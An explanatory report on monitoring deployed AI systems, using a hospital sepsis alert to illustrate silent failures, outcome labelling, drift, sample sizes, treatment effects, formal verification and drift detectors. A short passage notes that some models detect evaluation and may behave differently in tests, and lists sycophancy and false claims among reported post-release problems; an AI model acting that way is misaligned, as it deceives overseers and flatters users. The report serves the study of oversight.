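# Monitoring AI systems in use: why it is needed, why it is hard and what blocks it

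## What monitoring is and what a monitor can see

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring it repeatedly or continuously after an organisation has put it into use. Such systems include prediction models, which turn records about a person or a machine into a score; language models, which produce text; and agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching a database and then sending an email. Usually, a vendor builds or hosts the system and controls the model, its data and its updates, while a deployer, such as a hospital, bank or government agency, uses it in its own work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any measurement of a system in at least partial operation as monitoring, but the purpose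 of monitoring is mostly to detect change, which a single measurement cannot show.

Pre-release testing differs from monitoring because it evaluates a system before anyone relies on it, usually on prepared cases with known answers. A one-off audit uses live cases, but it ends, while monitoring continues. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of a hospital sepsis alert at four US health systems, each for a fixed period. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, that period ran from 1 August to 30 September 2024, so the study did not measure the alert's accuracy there in October.

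### Faults without an error message

Engineers have monitored ordinary software for decades. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for teams that run large online services, defines monitoring in terms of quantities such as query counts, error counts, processing times and server lifetimes. Engineers can use these numbers to detect a server that has stopped or slowed down. The numbers are much less useful for detecting a model's wrong answers, because a model is a calculation that accepts any input in the right format and returns a result in the right format, whether or not the result is true.

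A sepsis alert can fail without any visible error. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score is above a threshold chosen by the hospital. Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts to report one blood test in a new unit, so that every value reaches the model a thousand times too small. The model still returns a score between 0 and 100 on time, the servers are up, and the error count is zero. But a patient with sepsis scores 9, so no alert appears, and the nurse on duty sees the same screen as for a patient who is recovering.

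*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such faults silent failures, meaning that the system stays available and its responses stay technically valid while their quality falls. Language models fail in the same way, but their wrong answers are fluent prose instead of plausible numbers.

### Five things to look at

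Since the software does not signal its own faults, someone has to look for them in five places: the system's inputs, its outputs, its internal workings, the actions that it or its users take, and the real outcomes. Most of this evidence reaches a monitor through a log, a stored record of what the system received, produced and did, with times and version numbers. Version numbers are easy to overlook, but if a log does not record a switch between versions, results from two different models will appear as one trend. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model while more than 100 still used the first.

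**Inputs** are available soonest. For the sepsis alert, they are the data in the patient's chart. The first version of the model used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*), and the second uses 66 features (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The hospital has all of these data as soon as a nurse or a laboratory enters them. A monitor can count missing values, or compare this month's blood results with a baseline, meaning an earlier set of data or results that serves as the standard. Such a monitor would have caught the change of unit within hours. The natural baseline is the vendor's training data, but vendors normally don't share it, so a hospital may have to use data from its own first months of using the model instead.

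**Outputs**, here the scores and alerts, are available as soon as the model computes them. The hospital sees them directly, and the vendor sees them if it hosts the model or the hospital sends them back. A jump in the alert rate is easy to detect but hard to interpret, since it may mean that the model has gone wrong or that more patients have sepsis. Naveed and colleagues note that drift in a model's predictions can be observed without knowing the right answers, and for that reason does not establish that performance has fallen. A change in hospital routine can also raise the alert rate. At the three Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% later on. A hospital that began to discharge patients sooner would therefore see more alerts per score even if nothing was wrong.

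The vendor controls access to the model's **internal workings**. Epic's second model adds up the results of many small decision trees. Someone with access to the trees could estimate how much each input raised or lowered a score as soon as it appears, a technique known as feature attribution. The hospital gets only the score and whatever explanation the vendor chooses to display. Access to the trees could show, for example, when a score depends heavily on antibiotic orders, which the first version of the model used as a predictor. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for that version's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score based largely on the order gives the doctor little new information, and the doctor can't detect this from the score alone.

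The sepsis model produces no text, but many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A monitor can also read this written reasoning, or chain of thought, immediately if the vendor releases it. Neither attribution nor written reasoning shows whether the answer was right.

**Actions** follow within minutes or hours. The sepsis model can only put an alert on a screen. Staff then dismiss the alert, draw blood for a culture or start antibiotics, and the hospital's record system stores each step with a time. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists doctors' overrides of the algorithm among the things clinical monitoring should cover. This signal is also ambiguous, because a rising override rate may reflect worse alerts or greater staff fatigue. An agent takes actions itself, and the log is held by whoever runs the agent, which may be the vendor. Naveed and colleagues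 warn that the final response alone can conceal endless loops, half-finished tasks or unsafe steps the agent took to reach a correct answer.

**Real outcomes** come last and matter most. Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which someone judges an output. For the sepsis alert, it is whether the patient developed sepsis. The hospital holds the evidence, but no single chart entry contains the answer, so Wong and colleagues used a rule. They counted an infection as suspected when a patient had a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. They counted the patient as a sepsis case if a standard organ-failure score worsened by two points or more between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. The label may therefore need another day or more of records after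 the event, and the rule labels a patient with sepsis as not having it if nobody treated them for infection. Physician review of each chart is the accepted standard, but it is slow.

Other fields of medicine wait longer to learn whether a prediction was right, or never learn. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitutes for the true outcome: billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports a newer approach, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and these are compared with an imaging model's predictions. The extracted diagnosis can also be wrong, so the monitor is comparing two uncertain results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction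 Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect signals may miss the drift that matters to patients, while direct signals need a ground truth that may not be available.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Once the outcomes are known, a monitor can start counting. The table shows 1,000 hospital stays. Its numbers closely follow those of Tuttle and colleagues, with sepsis in 3.3% of stays and a threshold of 25 on the model's scale.

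| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 20 of 33, or 61%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are real cases, here 20 of 140, or 14%, which means six false alarms for every true one. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a model that never raised an alert would be right about 967 patients in 1,000 but miss all 33 real cases.

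Both figures depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model will catch more of the 33 patients with sepsis and will usually raise more false alarms per catch. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold because it is calculated from the scores. Pairing each of the 33 patients who had sepsis with each of the 967 who did not gives 31,911 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86, or roughly 27,400 of those pairs. A model can have this AUROC even when six in seven of its alerts are false.

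The results also depend on the unit of counting. The table has one entry per stay, based on the patient's highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour instead, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%. Two monitoring reports are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit.

Once a model is in live use, acting on its alerts can also make it look less accurate than it is. Tuttle and colleagues collected their data while the model's scores were hidden from clinical staff, so no alert could affect what happened to a patient. If the alerts were switched on and prompt treatment prevented organ failure in 8 of the 20 patients the model correctly flagged, the records would show 12 true alerts out of 140 and 25 cases of sepsis in all. PPV would appear to drop from 14% to 9% and sensitivity from 61% to 48%, though the model was unchanged and 8 people were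 better off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the observed PPV by about 65%.

An alert can also make a model look more accurate than it is. It may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the rule that defines sepsis, so the alert can help make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though they offer some reassurance, since sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and the new model replaced an older one in the same workflow. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how a model can do harm while its AUROC stays high. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to hold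 back treatment, the patient may die as predicted.

Withholding the alert from a random group of patients would give a clean comparison of outcomes with and without it, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult once staff depend on the alert. Their alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without the alert. This assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both treatment and outcome, which nobody can test. Real outcomes are the best evidence a monitor can get, but they still need interpretation.

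### Three ways the data can change

Measured performance may also fall because the world around the model changes. Dolin and colleagues sort such changes into three kinds. Here *x* stands for the inputs, *y* for the outcome, and P for how often each occurs.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y* given *x*) stays the same. For example, when a hospital takes over a geriatric clinic, it sees different patients, but a patient with a given chart runs the same risk as before. The model's average performance can still fall, because it may perform worse on the new patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the alert correctly stayed off for 91% of sepsis-free patients aged 34 to 69 but for only 68% of those over 69.

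Label shift is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* given *y*) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu. For the sepsis alert, suppose cases double to 66 per 1,000 in winter, but septic patients look much like those in summer. The model now flags 40 of them and raises 116 false alarms among the other 934 patients. Sensitivity stays at 61% and the AUROC is also unchanged, because both depend only on the distribution of scores within the septic and non-septic groups. PPV, however, rises from 14% to 26%. A hospital that monitored only PPV would conclude that its model had improved in winter and worsened in spring, when cases fell again.

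Concept drift is a change in P(*y* given *x*), the relation that the model learned. For example, a new guideline might lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics sooner, so that patients whose charts would once have marked them as healthy now count as sepsis cases. The inputs can look the same as before, in which case the change is visible only in outcomes. Concept drift is also the most neglected kind of drift in monitoring, covered by just two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed.

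The kinds of shift that these definitions separate can occur together in a hospital. One bad winter can bring older patients, more infections and new habits on the ward. Dolin and colleagues note that a test for covariate shift assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, which typically cannot be verified without testing that link too.

### What stands in the way

Three barriers keep deployers from making these measurements or interpreting them. The first is missing expertise. Many health systems lack people who can run such checks, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and participants in NIST's workshops described how hard it is to hire them. The second is opaque decisions. A person with both the chart and the score often cannot tell how the chart led to the score. The third is restricted access. The vendor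 holds the model and its training data, the deployer holds the charts and the outcomes, and neither normally has access to all of it.

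## What testing before release leaves unknown, and what monitoring can establish

These barriers would matter less if vendors could find every serious fault before release. Pre-release testing catches many faults before anyone gets hurt, but a clean set of tests rules out only fairly common failures, and only in cases that resemble the tests. Monitoring can fill part of this gap because it uses real cases, and often far more of them than testing does. Some of the limits of monitoring are mathematical and would remain even if a hospital had all the experts and access it wanted.

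### Rare failures

Suppose a system passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a service with a million uses a day could still fail 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the vendor would need three million tests without a failure and a reliable way to grade every answer.

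The true rate may be well below the bound, but even a much rarer fault can do damage at this scale. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would cause ten failures a day, and 10,000 tests would have a 90% chance of missing it.

Language models complicate testing because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the same input can lead to different outputs, so a model that passes a test case once may fail it on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given bad behaviour, instead of recording a pass or a fail. Most queries have a tiny probability, and the risk is often concentrated in a few. In a set of 1,000 test queries, the researchers measured how the probability grows from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%. The growth follows a regular pattern, which they extended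 to the worst 0.001%, or the single worst query in a deployment of 100,000. A developer can use this method to forecast a failure that no test has yet produced, but the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, and the developer has to know which behaviour to look for.

### Test cases and real use

Both the 3/*n* bound and the forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose 1% of the queries to a customer service model are in a language that the vendor never tested, and the model answers 5% of those wrongly. At a million queries a day, it would fail 500 times a day in that language alone, more than the maximum of 300 that the clean tests seemed to imply. Another 10,000 clean tests in the languages already covered would halve the bound but would not reveal this fault.

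Rao and colleagues argue that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. They also note that a model usually works inside a larger system of servers, tools and filters, which common benchmarks do not measure. They list security exploits, false claims and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them) among the problems people have reported after release.

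Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, which Rao and colleagues give as a reason to suspect that they behave differently in tests. If they do, the failure rate the vendor measures will differ from the one users experience, and more tests will make the vendor's estimate more precise without correcting that difference. Records of live use don't have this problem, because they show how the model behaved with real users.

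A hospital can narrow the gap with a silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its scores, as Tuttle and colleagues did. Ansari and colleagues observe that a model's performance can only be truly measured before it goes live, because after that its alerts can change patients' treatment. A silent trial on local patients is probably the best baseline a hospital can get, but it can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and next year's patients may be different.

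### Two worlds with the same charts

Monitoring continues after the trial ends, but what it can detect depends on the data it uses. A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients a month and a model that flags 200 of them for sepsis. In World A, nothing has changed since the hospital installed the model. In World B, a new strain of bacteria causes sepsis in patients whose charts used to indicate low risk. A new vaccine also protects many of the patients whose charts used to indicate high risk. The charts look the same in both worlds, and the model's inputs do not include vaccinations.

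| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Sepsis among the 200 flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Sepsis among the 800 not flagged | 40 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |

The charts and the model are identical in both worlds, so the scores, alerts, feature attributions and any written reasoning are too. A monitor that relies only on these will raise an alarm equally often in both. If the hospital sets it to give a false alarm in 5% of months in World A, it will also give an alarm in 5% of months in World B, where the model has lost half its sensitivity. A better drift detector or a larger sample would not help, because these data do not differ between the worlds. Counting sepsis cases would not help either, since there are 100 a month in each world.

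The hospital can tell the worlds apart only if it knows which patients had sepsis or has some signal that depends on it. Doctors' overrides may be such a signal, because a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient without an alert is getting worse. The argument applies only to pure concept drift, where the inputs don't change. Real changes often affect the inputs too, and a drift detector can then detect them. But if the detector finds no drift, that is not evidence that the model still works.

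### How many cases it takes

Ground truth makes a decline detectable in principle. In practice the hospital also needs enough cases. Suppose it knows that the sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 60% and wants to detect a fall to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of an alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of an alarm, known as the power of the test, when the fall is real. For a two-sided test, the number of sepsis cases it needs is

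*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1]² ≈ 190.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%, and 0.1 is the size of the fall. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital must establish the true outcome for about 6,400 patients to find 190 cases. At 1,000 stays a month, this takes more than six months.

That figure is optimistic because it treats the original 60% as exact. If the 60% is itself an estimate from an earlier period, the hospital needs about 390 cases in each period. Detecting a fall of five points instead of ten takes about 760 cases, even with an exact baseline. Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If the decline affects only a group with a tenth of the sepsis cases, the hospital would need more than five years to collect 190 cases from that group.

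PPV takes less work to estimate than sensitivity because staff need to review only the patients with an alert. Sensitivity also depends on the cases that the model missed, which are scattered among the many patients without an alert. In the earlier table of 1,000 stays, 13 of the 860 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a reviewer would read about 66 charts to find one missed case. Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which the hospital chooses the most informative cases for review, but they present monitoring with few labelled cases as an open research problem.

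When an outcome takes a long time to observe, checking a substitute outcome can shorten the wait. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a hospital checking how well a model built to predict 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival. The hospital would have results 25 days sooner, but it could miss a decline in accuracy that affects only predictions of later deaths.

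A hospital that monitors many measures can get too many false alarms. Suppose it tracks 50 measures, such as the sensitivity on each ward and the share of missing values for each input, and tests each one weekly at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the measures are independent, 92% of weeks will have at least one. Measures taken from the same patients usually move together, so the false alarms occur in fewer weeks, but the expected number per year stays the same.

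The simplest correction divides the 5% by 50, so that each measure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each week. False alarms then occur in at most one week in 20, but the hospital needs about 410 sepsis cases instead of 190 to detect the same fall in sensitivity. Dolin and colleagues favour methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These generally miss fewer real changes than the simple correction but produce a few more false alarms. Some also remain valid however often the hospital checks its data.

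### When treatment changes the answer

More cases do not help if acting on a prediction changes the outcome used to check it. A successful sepsis alert can look inaccurate because doctors respond to it and prevent the sepsis. Predicted risks can look inaccurate for the same reason. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication, so that 40 of them would have it without treatment. Doctors see the scores and treat all 100, which halves the number of complications to 20. The records then show a predicted risk of 40% and an actual rate of 20%, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

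An engineer who took the records at face value might recalibrate the model to give such patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the next 100 patients like these would go untreated, and 40 of them would have the complication. Ansari and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake. In their simulations with a published hospital model, the model's AUROC dropped significantly as more patients received an effective treatment because of its predictions, though its real predictive ability stayed the same. A hospital that saw such a drop might update or abandon a model that was saving lives.

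Machine learning researchers use the term performativity for the wider phenomenon, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts, and call the study of it performative prediction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) notes that researchers have found it in recommendation engines as well as in medicine. In the notation used for drift, P(*y* given *x*) now depends partly on the model. Asking whether the model is accurate can therefore mean asking whether its predictions match what happens while staff use it, or what would have happened without it. The hospital can observe the first directly. The second is a causal question, and answering it requires either an experiment or assumptions about why some patients received treatment and others did not.

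The experiment would randomly withhold alerts, which is ethically difficult and, as Ansari and colleagues add, would have to be permanent or repeated. They discuss two easier options. One is to monitor patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, which is simple but produces results that are hard to interpret. If complications do not fall, the model may be poor, staff may not trust it, or there may be no effective treatment. If they do fall, the reason may be the season or some other change in care.

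The other option is to add treatment to the model as an input. That works only if treated and untreated patients with the same chart are otherwise comparable, which is rarely true for published prediction models. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. It would then raise the predicted risk for patients whose risk the treatment has just lowered, widening the gap between prediction and outcome.

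In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used a form of cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from the expected result and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. In their version, the limit changes over time to allow for the effects of treatment. They illustrated it with a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, whose predictions became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. But in their simulations, excessive trust in the model could delay detection of a decline. One likely reason is that doctors who trust a model treat nearly everyone it marks as high-risk, which leaves few untreated high-risk patients to check it against. Ansari and colleagues add that the distortion from treatment also worsens as trust grows, and that the CUSUM method detects a change without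 measuring its size.

Their own correction does estimate the size. It starts from the observed PPV and adds back the cases that the model prevented:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients with an alert).

Suppose the 100 treated patients were the only ones with an alert among 1,000, and that none of them would have been treated without the model. The observed PPV is 20%. The model prevented 20 complications in the 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.02, and a tenth of the patients had an alert. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.1, or 40%, which is the risk the model originally predicted.

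Finding out that the treatment prevented 20 complications is the difficult part, because the hospital needs a causal estimate of the treatment's benefit, which depends on the untestable assumption about unmeasured factors. The method also covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient or stay and that influence staff only through alerts. This excludes a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Under the same assumptions, the negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who turn out not to be cases) needs no correction, because the model does not change the care of these patients.

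### Could proof replace monitoring?

Because monitoring has so many weaknesses, it would be better to prove before release that a system is correct. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, has recently become much more practical for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude language models, worked with the startup Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert work, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

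The team began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check whether it crashes. They rewrote the expected result of each test as a mathematical property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. For 239 such tests, the proofs show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The 3/*n* bound does not apply to these results because a proof covers every input in its range, whereas even ten thousand clean runs could miss a rare failure. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

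The guarantee holds only for a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may contain other bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". An error in the definitions or in the model of the machine can undermine a proof, and Keles points out that even CompCert and seL4, a compiler and an operating system kernel famous for their proofs, had bugs.

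A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the unstated rules of how a program should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A library that converted laboratory units wrongly could be proven never to crash and still cause the silent failure described earlier.

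Proofs about the AI model itself are harder. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem for a neural network *N*, which is to determine whether any input *x* that satisfies a condition *P* produces an output *N*(*x*) that satisfies *Q*. If *Q* describes an unsafe output and the verifier shows that no such input exists, the network is safe for every input that satisfies *P*. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. As of June 2026, existing verifiers could handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots.

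Faster verifiers would still need a property to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. A vendor could try to prove that a sepsis score never falls when a particular blood value gets worse, but it could not prove that the model flags 60% of patients with sepsis, because that also depends on the patients. Worlds A and B contain the same model, so anything a vendor can prove about the model alone is true in both, even though the model's sensitivity is 30% in one of them.

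For agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies stating the property to be proved as a bottleneck. Language models can translate a plain-English rule into grammatically correct formal logic, but the translation often changes the rule's meaning, so a proof based on it gives false assurance. The survey rates runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, treats proof and runtime monitoring as complementary.

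Proof can therefore replace some monitoring. If a hospital's software has been proved free of memory errors, the hospital has much less reason to watch for crashes caused by them, but just as much reason to check whether the alerts are right.

### Harm before detection

Unlike proof and pre-release testing, monitoring often finds a fault only after it has hurt someone. Dolin and colleagues warn that serious harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline. In the sample size calculation, the hospital needs 190 patients with sepsis for an 80% chance of noticing that the sepsis alert's sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%. The alert misses 95 of those patients, 19 more than it would have missed before the decline.

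Monitoring can prevent harm if it acts before the system's output takes effect. Runtime monitors for agents can do this because an agent has to request an action, such as a payment or a file deletion, before it happens. This works only when a rule can identify the action as unsafe in advance. No rule can do this for a sepsis alert that the system fails to raise, because nobody yet knows that the patient has sepsis.

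Blocking also has drawbacks. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes "shields" that intercept a robot's unsafe actions but slow down each step and disrupt its behaviour. One remedy is to have a verifier prove that the robot is safe without the shield in most situations, and activate the shield only in the rest. For agents, a runtime monitor's guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. It cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

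## How performance drift is detected, and how the methods do in controlled tests

When a declining model misses a case of sepsis, there is no alert for anyone to block or correct, so a hospital limits the harm mainly by noticing the decline early. Statisticians and engineers have developed several methods to detect it. Detection is only one step in monitoring, and each method fails under some conditions without its output showing the failure.

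### From baseline to response

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. For the sepsis alert, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. Fix a baseline and record the model's version. The baseline might be the months of a silent trial. A hospital that instead compares each month with the one before can miss a slow decline. If the error rate grows by half a point a month, no month looks much worse than the last, but after a year the model makes six more errors per 100 patients.

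2. Choose the measures and the groups of patients. The hospital might track missing blood results, the alert rate, sensitivity and PPV, both overall and by ward and age. It can do this only for groups that it records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening algorithm that ends up mostly in clinics with lower-quality imaging. A monitor could detect this from records of the equipment, but such records often don't exist.

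3. Compare a recent window with the baseline. A short window contains few cases, and a long one dilutes recent changes. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 8%, a 90-day window shows only 5.5% two weeks later. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used a 14-day window for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

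4. Set the alarm threshold in advance. Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding on the largest acceptable drop in performance, τ, and testing whether the real drop exceeds it. With enough data, almost any change is statistically significant, and a fall of half a point in sensitivity may not justify any action.

5. When the alarm sounds, establish the true outcome for a sample of cases, including patients without an alert. The sample sizes worked out earlier apply here too.

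6. Find the cause. It makes sense to check the data feed and the version log first, since a changed unit or a new model version is quick to confirm. After that come changes in the patients, in their treatment and in how staff record sepsis.

7. Match the remedy to the cause. A broken data feed needs repair, and a faulty update calls for a roll-back to the previous version. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to fit the observed rates, usually without changing how the model ranks patients, so it suits a change in how common sepsis is. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, which suits a changed relation between charts and outcomes. If the fault is dangerous and nobody can explain it, the hospital should withdraw the model.

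8. After any change to the model, record the new version and fix a new baseline.

The seventh step depends heavily on the sixth. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, argue that detecting a shift is not enough, because the right remedy depends on the type of shift. Existing tools help less at this point. According to Naveed and colleagues, these tools largely automate observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding.

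### The population stability index

A common detector for the third step is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the shares of patients in a set of groups have moved from the baseline. If *b* is a group's share at baseline and *a* its share now,

PSI = sum over all groups of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*).

Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. In Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a PSI of 0.1 to 0.25 counts as moderate drift and anything higher as substantial drift. These are the usual levels. Suppose a model sorts patients into three risk groups:

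| Risk group | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06, too low to trigger an alarm, even though a hospital with 1,000 patients a month would now have 300 high-risk patients instead of 200. If the middle group stays at 30%, the index doesn't pass 0.1 until the high-risk group reaches about 33%.

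The usual levels also don't depend on the number of patients. With ten groups and 100 patients in each window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so a small clinic that uses the 0.1 level will get false alarms most of the time. A large hospital can miss a change far too big to be due to chance.

Even when a large PSI reflects a real change in the data, it may have little to do with performance. Williams and colleagues studied a model that predicts, from what a nurse records on arrival, whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital near Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. For the patient's main complaint, one of the model's most important inputs, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. A hospital relying on it would have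 received alarms almost continuously for six years, but the model's performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. The average age of patients rose by 1.7 years, while the PSI for age stayed below 0.02.

### Two-sample tests

Two-sample tests do take the number of patients into account. They estimate how likely a difference at least this large would be if both windows came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of patients at or below each value. In the three-group example, 50% of patients were in the lowest risk group at baseline and 40% are now, a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 patients in each window, any gap above about 6 points is significant at the 5% level, so this test would raise an alarm where the PSI did not.

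With 100 patients in each window, the gap would have to reach 19 points to trigger an alarm. With 100,000, 0.6 points would be enough, and the hospital would get alarms about changes too small to matter. All the tests that Dolin and colleagues list also assume that the cases are independent. A sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for one person, and a test that treats these as scores from 96 patients will detect differences that don't exist.

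Images and long patient records are harder to test because they contain so many values. Testing each value separately requires a strict correction for the number of tests, and testing them all jointly tends to lose power. A monitor can instead train a second model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on cases it has not seen, the data have changed. Williams and colleagues trained one on their emergency visits, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70. Another option, black-box shift detection, tests the monitored model's outputs instead of its inputs. This suits a hospital that can see the scores but not the model, though it misses any shift that leaves the scores unchanged.

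Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, carried out an influential early comparison of these approaches. They took two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, and altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. They then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. Black-box shift detection did best overall, with these results:

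| New images available | Shifts detected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 79% |

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. With 10,000 images, the method detected every large shift but only 54% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it detected 66% of shifts. This is worrying for hospitals, where a fault may well affect only one ward or scanner.

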